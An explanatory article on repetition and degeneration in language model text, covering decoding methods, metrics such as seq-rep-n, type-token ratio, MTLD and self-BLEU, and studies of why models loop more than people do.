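# Measuring repetition in language model text, and training models to match human text

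## How do language models write, and when do they get stuck repeating?

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Software picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Assistants such as ChatGPT produce their answers this way. The result can differ measurably from human writing. For example, it may repeat a phrase too often, or use too many common words and too few rare ones. Researchers count such features to compare models with people, and some have proposed training models until their text has the same statistics as human text. Both the counts and the training depend on the model's probabilities and the rule for picking each piece.

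### Tokens, training and perplexity

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A typical vocabulary holds between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. For a text made of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the model supplies the probability of each token given all the earlier ones, and the probability of the whole text is the product:

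$$P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Large models have billions of them. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.4 after "The", and gives "has" a probability of 0.9 after "The dog", then the probability that a text starting with "The" continues with "dog has" is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

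Training sets these numbers. The usual way to think about it treats human writing as a sample from an unknown distribution, the human distribution, which gives the probability that people would write each possible text in a given setting. Nobody can look this distribution up. All anyone has is samples from it, namely the texts that people did write. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, state the aim in these terms: find a model whose samples resemble samples from the human distribution. The standard method is maximum likelihood training, which adjusts $\theta$ so that the training texts get the highest possible probability. In practice this means minimising

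$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_t\mid x^{(i)}_1,\dots,x^{(i)}_{t-1}\big)$$

where $i$ runs over the training texts and $t$ over the tokens in each. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a token adds a lot to the loss if the model gave it a low probability. Every prediction in the sum follows a beginning that a person wrote.

A model that only stored the training texts and their frequencies would give probability zero to any sentence not among them, as Aboulalaâ points out. A neural network avoids this by treating similar contexts similarly, so what it learns from one context carries over to others that were not in the training data.

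Perplexity measures how well the trained model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Lower perplexity means the text was easier to predict. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on 8 million web pages, predicted human text very well by the standards of the time. It reached a perplexity of 17.48 on WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, beating the previous record of 18.3 without training on that collection (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

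### From probabilities to text

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a decoding method is the rule for picking a token from them. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats each decoding method as a choice of a new distribution over the next token. This includes methods with no randomness, which put all the probability on one token. We should therefore compare the human distribution with the distribution that the model and its decoding method produce together. We call this the model distribution, and it differs for the same trained model under each decoding method.

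A toy example makes the differences visible. It extends one in Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020), and the probabilities are invented.

| Text so far | Possible next words |
|---|---|
| The | nice 0.50, dog 0.40, car 0.10 |
| The nice | woman 0.40, house 0.35, guy 0.25 |
| The dog | has 0.90, down 0.06, told 0.04 |
| The car | drives 0.50, is 0.30, turns 0.20 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step. After "The", it picks "nice" and then "woman", so it always writes "The nice woman", which has probability 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. It misses "The dog has", which is more probable, because "dog" is only the second most probable word after "The".

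Beam search reduces that risk by keeping several unfinished texts at once. With a width of two, it keeps "The nice" (probability 0.50) and "The dog" (0.40), extends each with every possible next word, and ranks the six results. "The dog has" ranks first at 0.36. In a longer text, the search would keep the best two of the six and continue. It can still miss the most probable text. Aboulalaâ considers beam search excellent where the input largely determines the output, as in translation, but notes that developers of conversational and creative systems have mostly abandoned it.

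Pure sampling draws the next word at random according to the model's probabilities. Over many runs, "The dog has" appears 36% of the time and "The dog down" 2.4% of the time, as the table implies. None of the other rules reproduces the model's probabilities. The problem with pure sampling is the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together have a noticeable one. Suppose implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, Aboulalaâ's illustrative figure. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one of them is $1-0.97^{500}$, which is practically 1, and all the text after a bad token has to continue from it.

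Temperature changes the distribution before the model draws a token. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ (this $T$ is the temperature, not the text length) and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T=0.5$ this squares each probability before rescaling, so the 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 after "The" become roughly 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. As $T$ approaches zero, the rule becomes greedy decoding, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. At any temperature above zero, every token keeps a nonzero probability. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that people find a good value for each application mostly by trial and error.

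Top-k sampling removes the tail by keeping the $k$ most probable tokens, discarding the others and rescaling. With $k=2$, it discards "guy" after "The nice", although that word had a quarter of the probability. After "The dog", it keeps the ill-fitting "down" and slightly raises its probability, from 0.06 to 0.0625. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) raised this objection to top-k in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, arguing that a fixed $k$ is too small where many words would fit and too large where only one or two would.

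Their alternative, nucleus sampling (also called top-p), keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p=0.9$, the set has two words after "The", three after "The nice" and one after "The dog". Chat systems commonly use it by default, together with temperature.

The next table gives the probability, in percent, that each method writes four of the possible phrases.

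| Method | The nice woman | The dog has | The dog down | The car drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam search, width 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure sampling | 20 | 36 | 2.4 | 5 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 27.6 | 37.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 29.6 | 41.7 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 0 | 0 |

Nucleus sampling can turn a likely token into a certain one, as it did with "has" after "The dog", which had a probability of 0.9. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, prove that this can make a repetition loop impossible to leave. For any $p$ above one half, once the token that continues the loop reaches probability $p$, it is the only candidate left.

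Some decoding rules act on repetition directly. N-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete an n-gram (a run of $n$ consecutive tokens) already in the text. Hugging Face warns that with $n=2$, the name "New York" could appear only once in an article about the city. Repetition penalties only lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, but they also penalize repeats that a good writer would want. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a strong penalty changed one model's output from "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus".

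### Degeneration

In 2019, two research groups documented how badly these rules can fail on open-ended text. In this failure, called degeneration, a model that predicts human text well produces repetitive, bland or incoherent output.

Welleck and colleagues trained a model on WikiText-103 and gave it the start of a sentence about a song with excerpts in several languages, "including French, Spanish". Under greedy decoding, the continuation alternated between Italian and Spanish a few times, reached "Portuguese", and then repeated only that word. GPT-2 also ended up repeating "Portuguese" when given the same prompt. With a little randomness, from nucleus sampling at the very low setting of $p=0.3$, GPT-2 still settled into "Spanish, Portuguese, Spanish, Portuguese". Another continuation from their own model was repetitive in a less obvious way. It repeated the same sentence with different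 details, saying that a basketball player was named to a first team on one date, then on another, then on a third.

The second example is the story that drew attention to GPT-2, a fluent news article about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI generated it with top-k sampling, and disclosed that it had picked its samples by hand and that repetitive text was a known failure. Holtzman and colleagues gave the same opening to GPT-2 Large, a smaller version of the model, and tried other decoding methods. Beam search with a width of 32 began with a plausible report of a study by researchers at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name over and over. With a width of 64 or more, it produced no text, because the most probable continuation it found was to stop. Pure sampling avoided the loop but soon became incoherent, calling the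 unicorns "Bolivian Cavalleros" and producing the line "They say, 'Lunch, marge.'"

Surprisingly, a model can predict human text well and still assign higher probability to repetitive loops. Holtzman and colleagues ruled out the explanation that beam search had missed human-like text with an even higher probability, because the model assigned human text a far lower probability than the loops. GPT-2 Large gave human passages a perplexity of about 12, compared with about 1.5 for beam search output. Human writing regularly uses words to which the model assigns fairly low probability.

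Aboulalaâ explains part of the puzzle with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet this happens only about once in 38,000 tries. Typical sequences contain around ten tails. Each of these is less probable than all heads, but about 17 trillion sequences have exactly ten tails. A search for the most probable text can therefore return very unusual text even if every probability in the model is right.

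The coin example does not explain why the unusual text should be a loop. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that human language by its nature avoids the obvious, while Welleck and colleagues mainly blame maximum likelihood training. The example also does not explain the nonsense under pure sampling. If GPT-2's probabilities had matched the human distribution, pure sampling would have produced text indistinguishable from human text, so some of those probabilities must have been wrong. Perplexity is a poor way to detect such errors. If an otherwise perfect model gave 3% of its probability to nonsense tokens at every step, its average loss would rise by at most $-\ln 0.97\approx 0.03$ per token. Its perplexity would rise by about 3%, say from 17.5 to 18, but a 500-token sample would contain around 15 nonsense tokens.

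The findings above come from 2019 models, and crude loops have since become less common in ordinary chat. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions, but much more in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. On problems from a high-school mathematics contest, they counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, 30% of responses from the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) notes that such a loop uses up the rest of the token budget. Higher temperatures make loops rarer, which is one reason model providers usually recommend values between 0.6 and 1, according to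 *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

How often models loop also depends on the kind of text. With default settings, Chen and Wang saw loops in 0% of generations from Qwen3-4B and 7% from Llama-3.1-8B when the prompt asked for prose, but in 21% and 16% when it asked for structured output, such as lists of records. These are fairly small open models, and the rates may not hold for the large commercial assistants. Repetition in those is easier to see across answers than within one. For *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) gave eighteen recent models the same writing tasks up to ten times each. All of the models reused the same opening words from one attempt to the next, some far more than others.

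## How are repetition and vocabulary measured and compared with human text?

Readers can easily notice when a passage repeats "Portuguese" dozens of times. Subtler differences, such as a slightly narrow vocabulary, show up only when researchers count words and phrases in many model-written texts and compare the results with human writing. The sentence "the cat sat on the mat and the cat sat on the rug" can illustrate most of these counts. If each word is one token, it has 13 tokens but only 7 types, or distinct tokens: "the", "cat", "sat", "on", "mat", "and" and "rug".

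### Repeated phrases within a text

A common measure of repetition, seq-rep-n, is the share of n-grams in a passage that duplicate others in it:

$$\text{seq-rep-}n=1-\frac{\text{number of unique }n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of }n\text{-grams}}$$

The cat sentence has 10 four-grams. Two of them, "the cat sat on" and "cat sat on the", occur twice, so only 8 are distinct and seq-rep-4 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. The result depends heavily on $n$. The same sentence scores 0.46 for single tokens and 0.33 for pairs, but 0 for runs of six, because no six-token run occurs twice.

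Welleck and colleagues averaged seq-rep-4 over 100-token continuations of Wikipedia articles. The human continuations scored 0.006, while their standard model's continuations scored 0.442 with greedy decoding. A 100-token passage has 97 four-grams, so the human passages averaged less than one duplicate and the model's averaged about 43.

Seq-rep-4 counts only exact copies. If the second half of the cat sentence became "the dog lay on the rug", the score would drop to zero, although the two halves would still have the same structure. The model's passage about the basketball player, which repeated one sentence with different dates, scored 0.277, compared with 0.744 for the "Portuguese" passage. The average score also doesn't show how repetition is spread across texts. A set of 100 texts averages 0.006 if one text loops and scores 0.6 while the other 99 contain no duplicates.

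A second measure, rep, applies to the model's predictions and not to text that it has generated. Researchers feed the model a human text and note, at each position, which next token it considers most probable. They then compute the share of these top predictions that already occurred in the last $\ell$ tokens:

$$\text{rep}/\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{x}_t\in\{x_{t-\ell},\dots,x_{t-1}\}\big]$$

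Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the top prediction at position $t$, $N$ is the number of predictions, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Replacing $\hat{x}_t$ with the writer's actual next token gives the human value. In the cat sentence, 6 of the 13 tokens had occurred earlier, but only 3 had occurred within the last four tokens. Because the result depends so much on the window size, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, averaged the results for windows of 16, 32, 128 and 512 tokens. With a window of 128, Welleck and colleagues found that 62% of their model's top predictions were repeats, compared with 49% of the words in the human text.

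The variant wrep counts a repeat only if it is also wrong ($\hat{x}_t\neq x_t$). Suppose a model's top prediction after "the cat sat on the mat and the cat sat on the" is "mat", but the writer chose "rug". This counts as a wrong repeat even though "mat" would also have been a good ending, because the measure penalizes any sensible repeat that the writer didn't use. In the main test by Welleck and colleagues, about 60% of the top predictions were wrong and 35% were wrong repeats, so more than half of the errors were tokens that had recently appeared.

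The same researchers also counted the different tokens among the model's top predictions, a measure they call uniq. The count was 11,800, compared with 19,800 different tokens in the human text. The model's greedy continuations contained 10,800 different tokens, a count they call uniq-seq.

Some of the difference in these gaps comes from looking only at top predictions, rather than from the model learning the wrong probabilities. In the earlier coin example, even a perfect model would predict heads on every toss, so its top predictions would contain one outcome where the real tosses contain two. Lagutin and colleagues report that, for a GPT-2 model with ordinary training, uniq was 12,639 for top predictions but 19,932 when they drew each prediction at random from the model's probabilities. The share of repeats fell from 0.489 to 0.373. A model can therefore miss the human values of rep and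 uniq even if its probabilities are right. These measures also don't capture how errors build up once a model continues its own text.

Another kind of test checks only whether a text is stuck in a loop. Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as looping if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated at least three times. Their test can detect a loop soon after it starts, but it misses loops that stop before the end of the passage. It would also flag a song that closes by repeating its last line.

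Pipis and colleagues studied mathematical reasoning, where formulas and stock phrases recur for good reasons. They used the much stricter test described earlier, which requires a run of 30 tokens to occur at least 20 times. Overlapping runs count, so a loop with a period of $p$ tokens must last $30+19p$ tokens before the test detects it. That is 49 tokens for a single repeated token and 220 for a ten-token phrase. The passages Holtzman and colleagues studied were at most 200 tokens long, so the strict test would have missed many of the loops in them, and loop rates from the two tests are not comparable.

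Both tests require exact copies. The labelling instructions in *Right On Q* (2026), a study of models with parameters rounded to save memory, also include near-verbatim repeats, in which a number or a word or two changes. The unit must recur about eight times in a row, or the repetitive passage must run for about 1,000 characters. A derivation redone in new words does not count, nor does a finite list of cases, but a list that counts upward without end does. An exact 30-token test cannot detect such an endless list if the repeated sentence is short. If a 12-token sentence contains a new number each time, every run of 30 tokens includes at least two of the numbers, so no run recurs.

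### The size and shape of a vocabulary

Counts of types, such as uniq-seq, allow a fair comparison only between equal amounts of text. The type-token ratio seems to solve this by dividing the number of types $V$ by the number of tokens $L$:

$$\text{TTR}=\frac{V}{L}$$

For the cat sentence it is 7/13, or 0.54. For its first six words alone it is 5/6, or 0.83. The ratio falls as a text grows because writers keep reusing common words and the words of their topic, so new types arrive more and more slowly. An empirical regularity called Heaps' law describes the growth as $V=\alpha L^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ below 1. Dividing by $L$ gives

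$$\text{TTR}=\alpha L^{\beta-1}$$

which falls with length. Take invented but plausible values, $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.6$:

| Words written | Types | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 315 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 1,256 | 0.13 |

The writer's style is the same in all three rows. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2025), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, measured how the type-token ratio falls as text gets longer, using six collections of English, Spanish and Turkish text with more than a billion words each. In all six, doubling the length of a sample cut the ratio by about a quarter. Their measurements start at 2.5 million words, so the exact rate may not hold for a chatbot's answer, but the ratio still falls with length. If one model writes longer answers than another, its type-token ratio will tend to be lower, even if its word choice is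 just as varied.

The ratio also doesn't measure how evenly a text uses its words. In an example from Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues, a ten-word text with two types has a ratio of 0.2 whether each type occurs five times or one occurs nine times and the other once. Word entropy distinguishes these cases, with a value of 0.69 for the even text and 0.33 for the uneven one. It is defined as $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is type $i$'s share of the text. The ratio also depends on grammar. The Turkish tweets had more than four times the type-token ratio of an equally large set of English tweets, because Turkish builds long words out of many parts.

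MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, corrects for length by asking how many words it takes for the type-token ratio to fall to a fixed level. The usual level is 0.72, as in *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that simulate patients with depression. Software reads the text from the start and recomputes the ratio after each word. When the ratio drops below 0.72, the software closes a stretch and starts afresh with the next word. An unfinished stretch at the end counts as a fraction. The software then does the same from the end of the text backward, and averages:

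$$\text{MTLD}=\frac{N/F_1+N/F_2}{2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words, and $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the numbers of stretches in the forward and backward readings. In the forward reading of the cat sentence, a stretch ends at the ninth word, where the ratio is 6/9. The four remaining words are all different, so they add nothing to $F_1$, giving 13/1 = 13. The backward reading also gives 13. The sentence is far too short for a reliable value, though, and *PSI-Bench* sets a minimum of 100 words.

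Correcting for text length requires choosing a parameter, which can also affect the results. *Measuring lexical diversity in texts* (Bestgen, 2024) found that, in three collections of texts by learners of English, indices that reduce all texts to the same length removed the effect of length, but the results were still sensitive to the parameter that sets the reduced length. MTLD's threshold of 0.72 is a similar choice, and changing it could change how texts compare.

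The Zipf coefficient describes the shape of a vocabulary. Researchers rank the words by frequency and fit the curve

$$f(r)=\frac{k}{r^{s}}$$

where $f(r)$ is the frequency of the word with rank $r$, $k$ is a constant and $s$ is the coefficient. With $s=1$, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, and the tenth a tenth as often. A higher coefficient means a steeper fall, with more of the text made up of common words. Human text usually comes out near 1.

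However, a single coefficient is only a rough fit. In the six large collections, the coefficient was close to 1 for common words but rose to between 1.8 and 1.9 for rare ones. The change came at a rank of about 5,000 in the English tweets and 58,000 in the Turkish ones. The coefficient also doesn't depend on which word holds which rank or on the order of the words, so swapping every "the" with every "cat" or shuffling the whole text would leave it unchanged.

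### Sameness across texts

Suppose that "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the rug" are two separate answers to the same request. Neither repeats a four-gram, so seq-rep-4 is 0 for both, even though the answers are nearly identical. To measure repetition between answers, researchers have to compare texts with each other.

One way to measure repetition across answers is to pool them and compute distinct-n, the number of unique n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. For a single text, distinct-n equals one minus seq-rep-n. For the pooled cat answers, distinct-4 is 4/6, or 0.67, because two of the three four-grams in the second answer also occur in the first.

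Like the type-token ratio, distinct-n falls with length. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) found a roughly linear decline as responses got longer in several collections of conversations and social media posts, which is unfair to models that write more. It proposed dividing the number of different tokens $N$ by the number that random drawing would produce:

$$\text{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

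$C$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $V$ here is the size of the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different tokens in $C$ draws if all tokens are equally likely. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result length-independent, but that is too strong for short texts. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the denominator for a 1,000-token text is 984, so the correction changes the score by less than 2%, although natural text reuses words much faster than equal-probability drawing does. The correction has more effect on large pools, where $C$ is comparable to $V$.

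Self-BLEU compares each text with the others. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in reference texts. In self-BLEU, the references are the other texts from the same model:

$$\text{BLEU}=b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \text{self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{BLEU}\big(y_i,\{y_j\}_{j\neq i}\big)$$

The $m$ texts are $y_1$ to $y_m$. The number $p_n$ is the share of a text's n-grams that occur in the references, counting each n-gram at most as often as a reference contains it. The factor $b$ lowers the score of texts shorter than their references. For the two cat answers, $b$ is 1 and $p_1$ to $p_4$ are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, so self-BLEU is about 0.76.

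A model can avoid repetition within each text and still write nearly the same text every time. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had a model write endings for a short story about a fire next door. At a temperature of 0.25, four of its five endings were "It was a fire." None repeats anything within itself. Conversely, if five 100-token texts each consisted of a different word repeated 100 times, seq-rep-4 would be 0.99 for every text, but self-BLEU would be zero because the texts would have no n-grams in common. Since seq-rep-n only measures repetition within a text, it cannot detect the problem with recent assistants that reuse the same opening words from one attempt to the next.

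Even across texts, the counts track wording much better than meaning. Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers to write five responses that differed in content, then to pick one and rephrase it five times. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", the rephrased answers included "Not much.", "It was pretty dull." and "Very little, it was uneventful." In three kinds of writing task, the best cut-off on distinct-n separated the varied sets from the rephrased ones with 67% to 77% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Ratings by other people reached 81% to 95%. Distinct-n tracked changes in temperature closely, and better than the human ratings did, which suggests that temperature mostly changes the wording.

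Self-BLEU also depends on how many references each text is compared with and how the text is divided. More references give more chances for a match, so two studies using different numbers of references can report different values for the same texts. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) compared models before and after nine generations of self-training, in which each generation is trained on text that the previous one produced. Self-BLEU showed no consistent change over five runs when the researchers split the output at line breaks, but it fell in all five when they used 50-token windows.

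The same experiment shows that these counts can all miss large changes in the text. With pure sampling and the line-break split, distinct-2, distinct-3, the repetition rate for four-grams and self-BLEU all changed by less than 0.024, in no consistent direction. But the logarithm of the vocabulary size fell by 0.81 bits, or about 43% fewer types, and cross-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, became 3.8 times worse. The common types that remained were used more evenly, which can offset a loss of rare words in an overall count.

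### The human value as the target

For most of these measures, a score below that of human text can be a sign of trouble, as can a score above it. Nearly half of the tokens in the Wikipedia text that Welleck and colleagues used had already appeared in the preceding 128 tokens. People repeat words such as "the" because grammar requires it, and names and technical terms because changing them would confuse the reader. N-gram blocking can reduce seq-rep-4 to zero, below the human 0.006, but it does so by removing repeats that a person would have written. Strings of random words would have a Self-BLEU close to zero.

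Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, can also be compared between generated and human text. Holtzman and colleagues argue that a decoding method should produce text about as predictable to the model as human text is, because more predictable text tends to be repetitive.

They compared decoding methods on this basis in 2019. GPT-2 Large continued the openings of web pages that were not in its training data, writing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. For self-BLEU, they compared each of 1,000 passages with the other 4,999. The loops column gives the share of passages that ended in a loop, according to their three-repeats test.

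| Text | Loops (%) | Perplexity | Zipf coefficient | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28 | 12.38 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Greedy | 73.66 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94 | 1.48 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22 | 22.73 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66 | 10.25 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78 | 6.88 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28 | 13.82 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
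| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86 | 3.48 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36 | 13.13 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Text from greedy decoding and beam search loops far more often than human text and has much lower perplexity. Text from pure sampling has the same Zipf coefficient as human text and loops no more often, but its perplexity is almost twice as high, which is consistent with the incoherent sample about Bolivian unicorns. Pure sampling would have looked like an excellent method if it had been judged only by loops or word frequencies.

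In a set of 5,000 passages, the loop rates amount to 11 passages for pure sampling, 14 for human text and 18 for nucleus sampling, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. Beam search comes within 0.01 of the human Zipf coefficient, closer than nucleus sampling, although more than a quarter of its passages loop. Wider beams have lower loop rates, but this appears to be largely because they produce shorter texts.

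Holtzman and colleagues concluded that only nucleus sampling met all their criteria. But top-k sampling with $k=640$ is very close to it in every column, and both methods can be tuned to approach human perplexity. They objected to such a large $k$ because the probability of the resulting texts varied widely, a sign of incoherent passages. An average perplexity near 12 can come from a mixture of very predictable and very unpredictable passages. They also collected human ratings, for a combined score called HUSE, because statistics alone do not measure coherence properly.

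The table describes one 2019 model continuing web pages, so it doesn't show how often a current assistant loops. The values in its human row are also for web pages, and would be different for song lyrics or legal contracts.

### Testing the fit to human regularities

Two sets of texts can have the same average but different distributions. In *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021), Meister and Cotterell compared whole distributions and used significance tests to check whether the differences could be due to chance. They trained several models on English Wikipedia: two transformers (the architecture behind today's language models), two older kinds of neural network, and a trigram model, which chooses each word using only counts of what followed the previous two words in the training data. Each model generated a million texts with each of three decoding methods: pure sampling,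 nucleus sampling, and beam sampling (a randomized version of beam search). They compared these with a million human texts that the models had not seen in training.

For most comparisons they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D=\max_{y}\,\lvert P_1(y)-P_2(y)\rvert$$

If $y$ is text length, $P_1(y)$ is the share of human texts with at most $y$ words, and $P_2(y)$ is the share of model texts with at most $y$ words. A distance of 0.5 means that at some length these shares differ by 50 percentage points. The significance test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of texts came from the same distribution.

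Almost every difference was statistically significant, as Meister and Cotterell had expected with so much data. With a million model texts and a million human texts, a distance of about 0.002 is significant at the usual 5% level. A significant result therefore shows only that model text and human text differ somehow, so the size of the distance matters more.

The distance between generated and human text in length was 0.031 for the better transformer under pure sampling and 0.481 for the same model under beam sampling, so the decoding method caused most of the mismatch. One of the older networks, an LSTM, had a distance of only 0.014. It also best matched human text in the share of very common words such as "that" and "so". Yet it was worse at predicting the next word in human text, with a perplexity of 49 compared with 24 for the transformer.

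The researchers compared the models' word frequencies with both Zipf's law and the human texts, using the 10,000 most common words. The trigram model with beam sampling produced the text closest to Zipf's law, at a distance of 0.119, compared with 0.148 for the human texts. But the researchers judged this text to be the worst, and its word frequencies were also the furthest from those of the human texts, at 0.251. The transformer with pure sampling was at 0.004. Human text is the better reference here because it doesn't follow Zipf's law exactly.

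But a direct comparison with human text does not establish quality either. Under pure sampling, the trigram model was only 0.005 from the human frequency curve, closer than three of the four neural models. A trigram model predicts each word from just the previous two, so it can hardly write a coherent article even when it uses each word about as often as people do.

Vocabulary growth was harder to reproduce. Meister and Cotterell compared the number of types in human and model texts of the same length, which avoids the type-token ratio's dependence on length. The transformers with nucleus sampling came closest to human text, but their vocabulary grew too slowly in longer texts, as expected if they start to repeat themselves. For every model and decoding method, the distance from human text increased with length. A comparison that stops at 200 tokens, as the GPT-2 one did, can miss differences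 that appear only in longer texts.

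## Why do language models repeat themselves more than people do?

GPT-2 Large ended 74% of its passages in a loop under greedy decoding, but only 0.22% under pure sampling, which is about the human rate. The model was the same both times, so its learned probabilities can't be the whole cause. Greedy decoding can't be the whole cause either, because it only picks the most probable token at each step, and there must be a reason those tokens repeat earlier text. Researchers have offered four explanations: people avoid stating the obvious, maximum likelihood is the wrong training objective, models pick up repetition from their training texts, and models learn parts of those texts badly.

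### Avoiding the obvious

Holtzman and colleagues suspect that human language avoids stating the obvious, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. He argued in 1975 that people in a conversation expect each other to say as much as the listener needs and no more. A speaker who follows this rule leaves out what the listener could have guessed. Text in which every word is the most likely one breaks the rule, so searching for such text produces writing less like a human's.

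The conjecture fits the very low perplexity of beam search output. It also fits Riley and Chiang's finding, cited in *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023), that degeneration is worse in tasks where more answers are acceptable. In translation, the input allows few acceptable outputs, so a likely sentence can still be informative.

But GPT-2 learned from texts whose writers were presumably following Grice's rule. If people seldom write the same sentence twice in a row, a good model of their writing should give the second copy a low probability. The copy can still be the most probable next sentence, since the remaining probability is split among thousands of other sentences. That might explain a first repeat, but not why GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Portuguese" the more often it had written it.

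### The training objective

Welleck and colleagues attribute the repetition to maximum likelihood training, which scores one token at a time, always following text that a person wrote. The loss doesn't measure whole passages or what happens when the model continues its own text. They proposed a different training objective to address this.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the objective and changing which earlier tokens the model could use. They found the n-grams that occurred more than once in each training text and, with a probability of 0.6, hid them from the model's attention, the part of the network that uses earlier tokens. The model still had to predict every word, but it could rely less on copying. For comparison, they trained other models with the same number of randomly chosen tokens hidden. All the models were GPT-2 networks using greedy decoding.

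| Training | Seq-rep-4, Wikipedia | Seq-rep-4, court documents | Seq-rep-4, web pages | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.326 | 0.422 | 0.679 | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 0.227 | 0.278 | 0.523 | 23.50 |
| Repeats hidden | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.111 | 28.26 |
| Human text | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.006 | – |

Maximum likelihood training therefore doesn't have to produce a model that loops this much. But hiding the repeats raised perplexity on Wikipedia by 29%, so the model had lost something that helps it predict human text.

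Changing the training objective also reduces repetition, and Li and colleagues argue that this works only because the new objectives discourage repeats in the training data. They tested ScaleGrad, which adjusts training in favor of words that are new to the passage. It cut seq-rep-4 from 0.326 to 0.044 when applied to all earlier words, to 0.069 when applied only to the repeated words (19% of the total), and to 0.109 when applied to a random 19%. Repeated words therefore matter more than others, but they don't account for the whole effect, since even the random 19% removed two thirds of the repetition.

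### Repetition in the training data

The main evidence that training data causes the repetition comes from another experiment in the same study. Li and colleagues took five text collections, sorted the texts in each by how often they repeated pairs of words, and cut each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words. They trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. In every collection, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. Sorting by repetition probably also sorts by topic and format, so the parts may have differed in other ways.

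The same pattern may help explain why chat assistants loop less than GPT-2 did. Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, had a seq-rep-2 of 0.48 before further training. After training on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers with little repetition, it scored 0.15. After training on instruction data made from the more repetitive Wikipedia texts, it scored 0.54. Making models larger helped less. In OPT, another family of models from Meta, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then leveled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily.

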